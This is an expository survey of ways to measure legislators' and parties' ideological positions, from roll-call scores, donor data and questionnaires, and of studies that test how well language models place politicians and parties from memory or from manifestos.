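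Duck-Mayr and Montgomery propose a model in which legislators can oppose a bill from either side. Each bill has a point of greatest support, and the probability of a yes vote falls as legislators get further from it in either direction. Applied to 438 House members and 846 votes, the model ranked Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Tlaib and Ayanna Pressley as the most liberal members. Where opposition comes from only one side, it gives nearly the same results as the standard model. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) proposes an alternative, which fit better than Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model on about 64% of votes in the 2001–2002 House. Either model seems a safer reference than DW-NOMINATE for politicians known for voting against their party from its far wing.

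### What a voting record leaves out

Legislators can vote only on what reaches the floor, and their leaders largely control that. If the leaders of Marsh's senate never schedule a bill on rent caps, she will have no vote on them, however strongly she feels. Her entry in an answer key should then be blank, because a missing vote isn't evidence that she is neutral.

Party discipline creates a different problem, because legislators may be pressured into supporting bills they dislike. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a guide to the scores, lists ideology, party organisations and constituents' demands as probable influences on a legislator's location. The pressure can be strongest outside the United States. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery cite an argument that in parliaments on the British model, the opposition votes strategically against nearly all government proposals. Ideal points in those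 parliaments may mostly separate government from opposition.

Legislators with similar average positions can also differ in how consistently they vote. *B-Call* (Reutter, Toro and colleagues, 2025) compares two such Chilean deputies from the same party. One voted consistently with legislators of similar views, while the other's votes ranged much more widely. A description such as "a reliable conservative" could fit the first and be wrong about the second, although an ideal point alone would barely distinguish them.

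Bills also bundle issues. Republicans objected to one spending bill for fiscal year 2020 because it raised domestic spending and, in their view, cut the military. Tlaib objected because it gave the military $733 billion, so a no vote on this bill does not by itself show a member's position on defence spending. Bill titles can also mislead. One of the votes on Lewis's list was on a large spending package attached to the "United States-Mexico Economic Partnership Act", and a model given only the title might report that the four had voted against trade with Mexico.

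Researchers can partly avoid mixing issues by estimating ideal points from votes on one subject. Poole and colleagues, for example, show how to select only the agricultural votes in the 1967–68 Senate. But they warn that the method works badly with too few votes, which will be the case for most of the narrow questions voters ask.

Some challengers for Congress have served in a state legislature, and their votes there are useful evidence of their policy positions. Researchers need another source for challengers with no legislative record.

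### Interest-group ratings

Advocacy groups publish scorecards that give each legislator a percentage score for voting the way the group wanted. The Republican Liberty Caucus's *Liberty Index 2026 US Senate* (2026), for example, scores Republican senators on 20 votes from 2025 that the group selected as advancing or undermining its principles, which include limited government and a non-interventionist foreign policy.

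The choice of votes largely determines what such a score means. *Rating Group*, a page from Vote Smart, a US organisation that collects information on candidates, warns that some groups pick votes that tend to favour members of one party. The ratings are still useful because the group's preferred side on each vote is known, so a scorecard can distinguish a left-wing protest vote from a conservative one. WelcomeStack's *Grades on the Literal Purity Test*, a critical commentary on one activist's ranking of congressional Democrats, reports that Tlaib voted "correctly" 99% of the time and Omar and Ocasio-Cortez 97%. That ranking places all three at the left end of the party, but Voteview does not.

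A grader can check the claim that the Republican Liberty Caucus gave a senator 80%, but not the claim that the senator is 80% libertarian, because that figure would change with a different set of votes. If a model's answer includes a rating without the group and the year, the grader can't tell which kind of claim it is.

### Inferring positions from donors

Donation-based scores cover challengers as well as incumbents, because a candidate doesn't need to have voted on anything or answered any questions to receive one. They rest on the assumption that people tend to give money to candidates whose views resemble their own, so two candidates who share many donors should be close together on the scale.

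There is good evidence that donations reflect donors' views. Bonica (2019), in *Are Donation-Based Measures of Ideology Valid Predictors of Individual-Level Policy Preferences?*, found that scores based on donations predicted donors' answers on a wide range of policies and distinguished between donors from the same party. The scores may be less accurate for the candidates who receive the money, because some donors give strategically to close races, some give to people who live nearby, and others like a candidate who is good at attacking the other party.

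Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, tested six measures of individual candidates' positions, based on donations, questionnaires, state legislative votes, Twitter followers, voters' perceptions and expert ratings. Nearly all the measures sorted candidates into the right party more than 95% of the time. Within a party they agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.57 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans. Dave Reichert's votes in 2010, for instance, placed him among the most liberal House Republicans, but his donors placed him in the party's conservative wing.

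They then compared each measure with a party-only baseline for predicting House votes between 2001 and 2012. Their test asks what share of the baseline's errors a measure removes:

(party-only errors − the measure's errors) / party-only errors.

If party alone predicts 90 of 100 votes correctly and a measure predicts 91, the errors fall from 10 to 9, an improvement of 10%. In the one Congress for which both were available, scores from Twitter followers removed 7.8% of the errors and scores from voters' perceptions removed 8.4%. For other measures the figure was often close to zero and sometimes negative. The same formula would suit tests of language models.

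The results were worse for newcomers, the group for whom alternative measures are most needed. No measure taken before candidates entered the House explained more than about a third of the within-party variation in their later DW-NOMINATE scores. State legislative votes predicted individual votes in Congress reasonably well, but few newcomers had such records. Some of the disagreement may come from the voting scores themselves, because of how they treat members on the far wings who vote against their party. Even so, a donation score is weak evidence that a model is wrong about which of two Democrats is further left.

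### Combining the sources

*Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) combines DW-NOMINATE, three donation-based scores and positions estimated from the wording of campaign websites to find what these measures have in common. Its data cover US House candidates from 2016 to 2024 who appear in at least two of the three types of source. There are 5,389 observations, each for one candidate in one election year. Challengers can be included if they have enough donors and a website that discusses issues.

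The method first measures the distance between each pair of candidates in each source. It then searches for a single set of locations whose distances best match those in all the sources. Because it works with distances, one source's scale can run from −1 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100.

The three sources agreed strongly on candidates' party but much less on where candidates stood within it. Among Democrats, donation scores correlated at only 0.017 with NOMINATE and slightly negatively with campaign platforms. The consensus scores correlated better with each source than the sources did with one another, but their correlation with Democrats' donation scores was still only about 0.2.

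The choice of source can reverse a finding. More conservative Democrats had more individual donors when their positions were measured by donation scores alone, but fewer when the consensus scores were used. The donation-based result is partly circular, because the same donations were used to measure both the candidates' positions and their fundraising. Tests of language models can be circular in a similar way. Voteview's scores are public, so a model that reproduces them may have learned the published numbers without being able to describe any senator's policies.

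Sources can agree and still be wrong, and Meisels and colleagues note that a source that departs from the consensus isn't necessarily less correct. For a benchmark that uses several sources, it is probably safest to test a model on pairs of candidates whom all the sources rank in the same order. This still leaves out specific policies, because a consensus score can place Marsh to the left of an opponent without showing whether she supports a rent cap.

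### Questionnaires and public statements

Candidate questionnaires contain direct questions about specific policies. Vote Smart's *Political Courage Test* (2024), for example, gave candidates for Congress questions on fifteen issues and room for longer explanations. The answers can therefore serve as a reference for individual positions, much as parties' official answers do in voting advice applications.

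The questionnaire's main weakness is that most candidates don't reply. Vote Smart (2016) reported that the response rate among congressional candidates fell from 72% in 1996 to 24% in 2016. In 2016, 32 of 416 incumbents (8%) returned the questionnaire, compared with 261 of 784 challengers (33%). It thus works best for candidates who have no roll-call record. The response rate was 16% among Republicans, 23% among Democrats and 39% among independents and third-party candidates, so a benchmark built only from respondents would over-represent minor candidates.

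Vote Smart fills some of the gaps by researching candidates' public records and publishing their likely answers. According to its *About the Political Courage Test*, Vote Smart doesn't infer an answer when the record is unclear. Citizens Count, which covers New Hampshire, similarly uses newspapers and Facebook posts in its *2026 Federal Candidate Survey* (2026) when candidates don't respond. These answers are useful, but a test should label them as inferred. Otherwise it may mark a model wrong for drawing a different conclusion from the same evidence.

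Dated public statements, such as speeches and campaign websites, have the widest coverage and can include details like Marsh's exemption for newer buildings. But candidates choose what to publish and can stay vague about anything unpopular. They can also edit their websites, and Vote Smart lets them change their questionnaire answers at any time, so researchers should save a dated copy of each source.

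| Source | Covers challengers? | Best suited to checking | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single roll-call vote | Only those who have held office | What a politician did on one bill | The vote may not reveal the reason |
| DW-NOMINATE score | Only those who have served in Congress | Broad left-right order | Misplaces some far-wing rebels |
| Interest-group rating | Rarely | Agreement with one group's agenda | The group picks the votes |
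| Donation score | Yes, with enough donors | Broad order where other data are missing | Weak within parties |
| Candidate questionnaire | Yes, if they reply | A stated position on a specific policy | Low and uneven response |
| Dated public statement | Usually | Details, conditions and changes of mind | Vague or selective wording |

### When a statement and a vote conflict

Some apparent conflicts disappear once the researcher learns why the politician voted that way. In 2017 Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, voted with every Democrat against his party's bill to replace the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. He said the bill fell short of his promise of full repeal. If a model described Biggs as a supporter of the law because of this vote, the description would be the opposite of his position. His explanation could be self-serving, but it is better evidence of his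 stated position than the vote alone.

The researcher should therefore first check that the vote and the statement concern the same policy. Marsh could support a rent cap but vote against a bill that combined it with a cut in housing benefits. The researcher should also look up the stage of the vote, since a vote against opening debate isn't always a vote against the policy, and look for any explanation Marsh gave at the time.

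The next thing to check is the dates, because Marsh may have changed her mind between an old vote and a new statement. In that case, the statement is the right reference for what she supports now, and the vote is the right reference for what she did at the time. An answer that calls her a lifelong supporter of rent caps would be wrong, even though she clearly supports them now.

Sometimes a politician's statements and votes really do conflict. Marsh might promise a rent cap in March, vote in May against a bill that contains only the cap, and never explain why. The answer key should then keep both entries and accept an answer that reports both, such as "She promised a rent cap in March but voted against one in May." An answer that gives only the promise is incomplete, and one that says she has consistently supported the cap is false. If the question is only how she voted, the roll call answers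 it.

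## Placing politicians and parties from memory

Researchers can test what a model has learned about politics by giving it only the name of a politician or party, so that it has to answer from memory. They have done this for individual politicians in the United States and Switzerland, and for parties in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. Models usually get the broad left-right order about right, but they do less well at telling members of the same party apart and at judging how much attention a party gives an issue.

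### From pairs to a scale

Asking a model to rank 100 senators from left to right in one list works badly. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), Wu, Nagler and colleagues report that ChatGPT sometimes returned only part of the list, gave a different list the next time, or refused. If a researcher instead asks for a score for each senator, nobody knows what scale the model is using. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025), which ranks US federal agencies, gives this uncertainty about the scale as a reason to ask about two agencies at a time.

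In a pairwise comparison, the researcher asks which of two senators is more conservative, repeats the question for every possible pair, and converts the answers into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for rating competitors from the results of their matches. Here a match is one question, and the senator whom the language model names as more conservative wins it. If the two senators' scores are a and b, the probability that the first one wins is

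P(first wins) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

It follows that the logarithm of the odds of winning equals a − b.

Suppose a researcher asks a model about three invented senators, Adams, Brook and Cole, asking 20 times per pair which one is more conservative. The model picks Adams over Brook 15 times, Brook over Cole 15 times, and Adams over Cole 18 times.

| Pair | Wins | Odds | Difference in scores |
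|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Brook | 15 to 5 | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Brook and Cole | 15 to 5 | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Adams and Cole | 18 to 2 | 9 | ln 9 = 2.20 |

Scores of 2.20 for Adams, 1.10 for Brook and 0 for Cole fit all three results exactly. Real answers rarely fit any set of scores exactly, so the software searches for the scores that make the whole set of answers most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so the researcher can set any one senator's score to zero.

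The distances in this example depend on the model occasionally reversing its usual answer. If it had named Adams over Brook and Brook over Cole every time, researchers could infer the order but not the distances, because larger distances would always fit the answers slightly better. Researchers add a statistical correction to keep the scores from moving apart without limit, and for a very consistent model this correction largely determines the distances. The order on such a scale is therefore more reliable than the spacing.

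### US senators

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the 102 people on their list of senators for the 2019–2020 Congress, which gives 5,151 possible pairs. For each pair, they gave ChatGPT-3.5 the senators' names, parties and states and asked which senator was more liberal, based on voting records and statements. When both were Republicans, they asked which was more conservative, because ChatGPT often replied that neither was liberal. They ran all the pairs three times and counted a tie as half a win for each senator.

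ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to current chatbots. But the study introduced a method that others have adopted, and its headline figure shows how easily such results mislead. The model's scores had an overall correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the standard left-right scores from roll-call votes, but the correlation was 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Squaring the Republican figure gives 0.42, so the model's scores account for less than half of the variation in Republican senators' DW-NOMINATE scores.

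### What party alone predicts

The overall correlation is so high mainly because the two parties are far apart. Some illustrative numbers show how much party contributes. Suppose that two parties of equal size have average scores 0.85 apart, and that members of each party vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.15. Party differences then contribute (0.85 / 2)² = 0.181 to the total variance, and differences within parties contribute 0.15² = 0.023. A party-only baseline, which gives every senator the party's average, has a correlation with the true scores of

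√(0.181 / (0.181 + 0.023)) ≈ 0.94.

The baseline gets 0.94 without distinguishing any senator from a party colleague. A model that gives party colleagues different scores can add surprisingly little. The next table uses the same invented parties and assumes that the model's scores have the right party averages and spread.

| Correlation within each party | Overall correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 (random order within each party) | 0.89 |
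| 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A model that randomly shuffled the members within each party would still reach a correlation of 0.89, so an overall correlation of about 0.95 doesn't by itself show whether a model has any information about individual politicians.

Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, compared models with a party-only baseline. They used 1,000 votes to estimate left-right scores, from 0 (right) to 10 (left), for 225 members of Switzerland's lower house who served between 2015 and 2019. They then asked GPT-5 to predict each member's score from the member's name, party and parliamentary group, and told it not to rely only on the party label.

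| Method | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same average score for everyone | 2.29 | none |
| The average score of the member's party | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 with name and party | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 with three scored examples as well | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 with examples and a summary of the member's committees and other affiliations | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Giving each Swiss politician their party's average score yields a rank correlation of 0.97, with less than half the error of the model that reached 0.94, so the model's correlation doesn't show detailed knowledge of individual politicians. Smaller models did worse. Qwen3-32B had an average error of 1.11, and the Swiss model Apertus-8B's error of 2.01 was not much better than the error from giving everyone the same score.

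The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5, since the party averages came from the same votes that it had to predict. The baseline therefore already had the right position for each party, while GPT-5 had to estimate it. Some of GPT-5's error came from generally placing Social Democrats too far to the right, including one member with a voting score of 9.0 whom it placed at 6.5. But its errors also varied more among Social Democrats than in any other group.

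A fairer test of how well a model distinguishes individual politicians would subtract each party's average from both sets of scores and compare what remains. If a model places every Social Democrat two points too far right but in the correct order, this test would still score the order as correct. The two-point error matters to voters, so the researcher should report it separately.

### When the model and the voting record disagree

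The weak correlation among Republican senators could also reflect a problem with the reference data. Senators' ranks in ChatGPT's scores differed from their DW-NOMINATE ranks by an average of 8.31 places, and nine of the ten largest gaps were for Republicans. By their votes, Mitch McConnell was the 38th most conservative senator and Chuck Grassley the 48th, but ChatGPT's scores placed them second and eighth. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's scores reflect these senators' public support for Donald Trump, his policies and his nominees, which roll-call scores don't capture.

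ChatGPT named Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren as the most liberal senators. DW-NOMINATE puts Sanders closer to the centre because he sometimes votes against Democrats from the left. The same voting pattern makes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look moderate. ChatGPT's placement of Sanders is probably the better one.

Wu and colleagues also checked ChatGPT's scores against a survey by Hopkins and Noel, in which 1,110 political activists compared pairs of senators in April 2021. ChatGPT's scores predicted the activists' ranking better than DW-NOMINATE, which is based on roll-call votes, both overall and within each party. Adding DW-NOMINATE to ChatGPT's scores did not significantly improve the prediction.

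As with expert surveys, such agreement may partly reflect a politician's reputation. Activists who judged McConnell by his prominence in the party would rate him as very conservative, and so would a model trained on the same news coverage. Tests on narrower issues can help separate reputation from knowledge of a politician's positions.

### Gun control and abortion

Some senators depart from their party or their general reputation on particular issues, so a model that relied on either would misplace them. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the 5,151 comparisons, first asking which senator was more likely to support gun control and then which was more in favour of abortion rights.

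The gun scale differed from the general one, especially within parties. Among Democrats, their correlation was only −0.57, negative because higher scores mean more support for gun control on the gun scale and more conservatism on the general one. Sanders, the most liberal senator on the general scale, was in the middle of the Democrats on guns, which fits his cautious record in a state with many hunters. Mark Kelly, a centrist on the general scale, was among the strongest supporters of gun control, for which he has campaigned since a gunman shot his wife, Gabby Giffords. Pat Toomey, who has supported background checks, was the Republican who most favoured gun control.

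On abortion, ChatGPT placed Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, the two Republicans who describe themselves as pro-choice, among the Democrats. It also set apart Joe Manchin and Bob Casey, two Democrats who called themselves pro-life.

A party-only baseline would get all of these senators wrong, so they are better evidence of the model's knowledge of individual senators than the correlation of 0.967. But they are famous exceptions, and journalists have written a great deal about them. Wu and colleagues present them as signs that the scales are plausible and do not count how many of the senators who depart from their party the model identified. A senator who quietly disagrees with the party on one gun bill would be a harder case, and nearly all state legislators are less well known than any senator.

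The scores also helped predict ratings from interest groups. Among Republicans, the gun scale explained 21% of the variation in grades from the National Rifle Association, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. Within each party, the abortion scale also predicted grades from NARAL, an abortion-rights group, better than DW-NOMINATE did. These results support the order of senators on each issue. They don't show whether the model could correctly state what a senator supports, such as background checks but not a ban on certain rifles, which a voter is more likely to ask about.

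### European parties: reputation or policy?

Di Leo and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind for parties. They gave GPT-3.5 the original-language names of two European parties, their countries and a year, and asked which party was more right-wing. They did this for nine European Parliament election years from 1979 to 2019, pairing parties across borders as well as within countries. For 2019, the 291 parties in the expert data alone gave 42,195 pairs. They asked each question seven times, kept the most common answer, and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into scores.

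*Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, by Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, shows that newer models still match expert surveys more closely than coded manifestos. These are the correlations for 2009.

| Reference data | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Voters' own placements of parties | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Coded manifestos | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

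The better models' scores were much closer to those of the experts and voters, but hardly any closer to those from the manifestos. This fits Di Leo and colleagues' view that the scores reflect a party's reputation more than its policies. On that view, GPT-4o is better than GPT-3.5 at reproducing what informed people think of a party, which can differ from what the party has promised.

The manifesto data partly explain the low correlation. The experts' placements also had a correlation of only 0.44 with the manifesto scores in 2009, so a model that matched the experts perfectly would have done no better than GPT-4o. Some manifesto scores are also clearly wrong. The Communist Party of Greece has a score of 70.59 on a scale where 100 is the extreme right. Di Leo and colleagues think this was probably a coder's typo. When they removed this party and another left-wing Greek party, the correlation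 between GPT-3.5 and the manifestos in southern Europe rose from −0.11 to 0.55.

The correlation also depends on how the left-right index is calculated. GPT-3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the 2009 manifestos on an alternative index that treats valence issues separately, compared with 0.45 on the standard index. The model's scores may therefore be closer to the content of the programmes than the table suggests.

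Party change is a better test of the reputation argument, because a reputation can outlast the policies that created it. Di Leo and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5's scores for parties moved right between two elections when the parties had moved right according to experts, manifestos or voters. In most periods they found no reliable relationship, even though each question named the year. The other sources also agree poorly with one another about how parties moved, so the failure isn't specific to language models, but GPT-3.5's scores still can't support a claim that a party has moved.

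In a clearer case from the Swiss results, the best-performing version of GPT-5 generally placed members of the Green group further left than their votes did. According to Yuan and colleagues, observers often put the Greens to the left of the Social Democrats, and the party has a history of working with communists. Between 2015 and 2019, though, its members often voted closer to the centre to strengthen alliances with the centre. The model's answers matched the party's usual image better than its voting in those years.

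The wording of a question can also lead a model to answer about reputation. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* ranks US federal agencies by asking models which of two agencies "is perceived to be more liberal". Perception is a legitimate subject, but researchers shouldn't treat the answers as evidence of what the agencies do. Wu and colleagues mentioned voting records and statements in their question, but nobody can verify that ChatGPT used them.

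### Could the model be repeating published scores?

A high correlation with DW-NOMINATE or the expert surveys would mean little if the model had memorised their published scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's training data covered the existing measures, since the model could define them correctly when asked.

They give several reasons to think the model wasn't just copying. Its placements of Sanders and McConnell differ from DW-NOMINATE's, and it puts Manchin to the right of Collins, whereas DW-NOMINATE puts every Democrat to the left of every Republican. They also compared the model's scores with DW-NOMINATE, a donation-based measure and the activists' ranking. Across all senators, each of the three remained related to the model's scores after they accounted for the other two, so no single published measure explains the model's answers, though a blend of several still could.

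Wu and colleagues' strongest check used a vote that took place after the model's training data ended in September 2021, so the model can't have memorised it. In 2022, fifteen Republican senators joined all the Democrats to pass the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun law. The gun scale helped to predict which of 45 Republicans voted for it, even after the researchers accounted for DW-NOMINATE. With only 45 senators, though, the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

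Di Leo and colleagues checked whether models could have seen the party scores they are tested against during training. They looked for files from the main party datasets' websites in 103 releases of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training. Most of the files that a crawler could open were codebooks and other documentation, and most links to data were broken or blocked. This is mildly reassuring, but the search deliberately skipped ordinary web pages, so it would have missed a table of party scores copied into an article. Most developers also don't disclose everything they train on.

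Di Leo and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5's scores with the scores for manifestos from elections held after its training ended. The correlation was about 0.5, roughly the same as for earlier elections. The scores for the later manifestos were not in the model's training data. The model didn't need information about the new programmes either, because most parties stay close to their earlier positions, so a party's reputation is usually enough to predict its next manifesto.

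### Order without level

Pairwise questions only require a model to rank parties or politicians. Voters also ask about levels, such as how much a party cares about welfare. Attia and Chudziak tested both kinds of question, using coded manifestos from Japan's 2021 election and South Korea's 2020 election. Their study measures salience, not which side a party took.

The researchers chose the four largest and best-known parties in each country and ten policy categories, and asked seven models the same 100 questions. Eighty questions were each about one party and one issue, with four levels of emphasis to choose from, ranging from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". For the other 20, the models had to pick which of a country's four parties gave an issue the most emphasis and which the least. The answer key was based on how much of a party's manifesto was about the issue. Less than 1%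 counted as no priority, 1–5% as minor, 5–10% as moderate and more than 10% as a core priority. The results leave out the "Economic Goals" category, which was misleading.

| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Give one party's exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Give the level to within one step | 58.8% | 80.7% |

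The last column of the table shows the score from giving the same answer every time. The models scored about 58% both on naming the party that emphasized an issue most and on giving exact levels of emphasis. The first score is more than twice its baseline, but the second is well below the score from always answering that the issue was not a priority. The contrast was sharper on the six issues where the parties really differed, with 69.6% correct on the party with the most emphasis and 21.9% on exact levels.

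The models also often put the right party first when most of their levels were wrong. Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels that each model had given them one at a time. In the 36 cases where this produced a single top party, it was the right one 52.8% of the time, although only 24.3% of the levels behind those rankings were correct. The models mostly set the levels too high, calling an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of answers, when the manifestos justified this in 33.7%. If a model raises every party's level by a similar amount, the order stays the same.

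Attia and Chudziak suggest that models never learned the levels, because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but almost never give the percentage. When the researchers put the correct levels for all four parties in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale. But this doesn't prove that the models lacked the knowledge, since copying a level from a prompt is much easier than converting a general impression into one.

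The labels may explain some of the errors. The models were given the levels in words, while the answer key defined them by percentages. A manifesto's statements are divided among 56 categories, so the average share is less than 2%. An issue with 4.5% of the text has more than twice that share, yet it counts as minor in the key. A model that called it a moderate priority would be wrong by the key but not obviously wrong in ordinary language. A test with more levels, or one that stated the percentages, would show how many of the errors come from the labels.

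### Abstention and the reading of answers

The instructions in the Japanese and South Korean test told models to say they didn't know if they weren't confident. The models differed far more in how often they did this than in how often they were right. The table's last column shows each model's correct answers as a share of the questions it attempted.

| Model | Exact level correct | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
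|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 20.8% | 54.2% | 45% |
| Cohere Command-A | 22.2% | 15.3% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 12.5% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21.1% | 5.6% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.4% | 4.2% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 16.7% | 1.4% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 0% | 26% |

Claude Sonnet ranks second from last overall but clearly first on the questions it chose to answer, where it scored 45%. It may have attempted the easier questions, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the other models' scores. It was two or more levels off on only 2.8% of all questions, compared with 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A voter would surely be better off with "I don't know" than with a confident answer that is two levels off, but a test that counts abstentions as errors treats the two as equally bad.

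Many pairwise tests don't let the model abstain. Di Leo and colleagues required GPT-3.5 to reply with exactly "Party 1" or "Party 2". The model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 99.97%, far higher than its accuracy justified. One small model, Falcon 7B, answered "Party 1" every time.

The way researchers extract an answer from a longer reply can also change the results. Attia and Chudziak asked each model which party gave an issue the most emphasis, then checked whether the model had also rated that party highest when asked about each party separately. When models had to end their replies with a verdict in a fixed format, the two answers agreed in 86.2% of cases. In a second run without that line, a program looked for a phrase such as "most emphasis" and took the nearest party name, and agreement fell to 58.0%. Much of the apparent inconsistency came from the program rather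 than the models. In 24.6% of replies, the program recorded the same party as giving the issue both the most and the least emphasis.

The study covers only eight large parties in two countries, and all the questions were in English. Its answer key also includes the coders' mistakes. The study is good evidence that researchers should test order and level separately and give each its own baseline. Whether the same gap exists for individual politicians, or for positions rather than salience, is still unknown.

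### Models as a panel of raters

Because one model's memory may be unreliable, a researcher can combine answers from several models, as expert surveys do with specialists. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) did this for 80 parties in the Middle East and North Africa, where manifesto coding and expert surveys have little coverage. Nine models from eight companies placed the parties on sixteen scales from −10 to +10, covering subjects such as the economy, religion and the state, and relations with Iran. The published score is the median across models, which limits the effect of one badly mistaken model. Questions that don't apply to a party are left blank rather than scored as zero.

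The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Written definitions of the scales helped. One model gave Israel's Likud +4 for commitment to liberal democracy when it had no definition, apparently because the party takes part in elections, but −3 when it had a definition that also covered how a party uses power.

An average score can be worse than no answer when models interpret a question differently. The largest disagreement was over whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew Syria's government and then replaced it, supports or opposes the existing regime. Five models placed it at −9 or −10, and the other four at +7 or +8. Their explanations gave the same facts but differed on whether "the regime" meant the old government or the new one. The average would have been near zero, which matches none of the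 models' answers. Gara's dataset marks such cases as contested and publishes a range.

Agreement between models still isn't evidence that they are right. They were trained on overlapping text, so their scores could all reflect the same mistaken reputation, and Gara has not yet compared the scores with independent human ratings. In a small check that suggests the problem is real, one of the models scored 117 entries again from cited documents. Its new scores differed from its earlier ones by 3.7 points on average, while models working from memory typically differed from one another by only about two. The correlation between its two sets of scores was 0.65, and the scores for 44% of the entries changed by at least three points.

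## Placing parties from a supplied text

When researchers give a model a party's manifesto and ask where the party stands, the model has to find the relevant passages, interpret them and turn them into a point on a scale. It doesn't need to remember anything about the party. Most of these tests cover parties, but one study also places US senators from their tweets. The models put parties in roughly the right order on most issues, but they are less reliable at judging how far apart the parties are and which issues matter most to each party.

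### Summarise, then score

A manifesto can run to more than 150 pages but cover an issue in only two sentences. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues therefore divided the task into two parts for their 2025 paper in the American Journal of Political Science, *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*. The paper covers six policy issues in 235 European manifestos written in 21 languages.

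GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote an English summary, 300 to 400 words long, of what a manifesto said about one issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or returned "NA" if a summary gave no clear position. This produced nine scores for each manifesto and issue. A second round, with three scored examples in the prompt, brought the total to 18, and the researchers used the average.

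The prompt described every point on the scale. On taxes and spending, for example, 1 meant high public spending paid for by high taxes, 4 meant a balance, and 7 meant minimal spending and very low taxes. In an early trial, the researchers got worse results with an 11-point scale that described only the two ends, as the expert surveys do.

Skipping the summary also made the results worse. In a trial with 16 manifestos, Claude returned "NA" for 5% of scores when given summaries and 46% when given full texts. GPT-4o's correlation with the experts fell from 0.79 to 0.52, though Gemini's hardly changed. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may need the summaries less.

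The first column of figures below shows how closely the averaged scores matched expert surveys. The last column shows how closely scores from the Manifesto Project's human coding matched those surveys.

| Issue | Models and experts | Two halves of an expert panel | Human coding and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Social policy | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
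| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The study's headline range of 0.87 to 0.92 covers only the first four issues. The results for the other two were also less stable. In a run about three months earlier, the correlation was 0.76 for the environment and 0.40 for decentralisation.

### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

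Experts disagree about where a party stands, so their average depends partly on who happened to answer, which no model can predict. To estimate the size of this effect, Benoit and colleagues randomly split each country's experts in an early-2000s survey into two groups and correlated the groups' average placements. They repeated the split 1,000 times, and the middle column of the table shows the result. On taxes and spending, the models agreed with the experts about as well as the two halves of the panel agreed with each other.

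Benoit and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, but they are not a strict one, and the models slightly exceed them on social policy and immigration. Half a panel gives a noisier average than a whole one. If two halves correlate at r, a standard correction (the Spearman-Brown formula) estimates the correlation between two full panels as

2r / (1 + r).

For taxes and spending this is 2 × 0.88 / 1.88, or about 0.94. A measure with no error of its own would correlate with one full panel at the square root of that, about 0.97. The models therefore did very well but probably had more room for improvement than the table suggests.

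This comparison scores the models against the experts' answers, so it can't show that the models do better than the experts. Benoit and colleagues' summary of the study on the journal's website nevertheless appears under a heading that says language models place political texts "Better Than Experts".

Decentralisation is the one issue on which the models fell far below the ceiling. Experts place parties across the whole scale, but nearly all the manifestos favour giving more power to regions. The human coders found the same pattern, so the models seem to have read the texts correctly, and the texts leave out what the experts know. A voter who uploads such a manifesto could get a faithful summary and still be misled about what the party would do.

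The researchers also tried a check that needs no experts. Theories of coalition government predict that a coalition's agreed policy will lie somewhere between the partners' own positions. For 23 coalition agreements, the models' scores fitted this prediction 64% of the time, compared with 38% for scores from human coding.

### Reading or remembering?

A model that recognises a party might answer from memory even when given the manifesto. Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. This is good evidence that the names had little effect on the scoring. But the models that wrote the summaries had seen the full manifestos, including the names, so memory could still have influenced the summaries.

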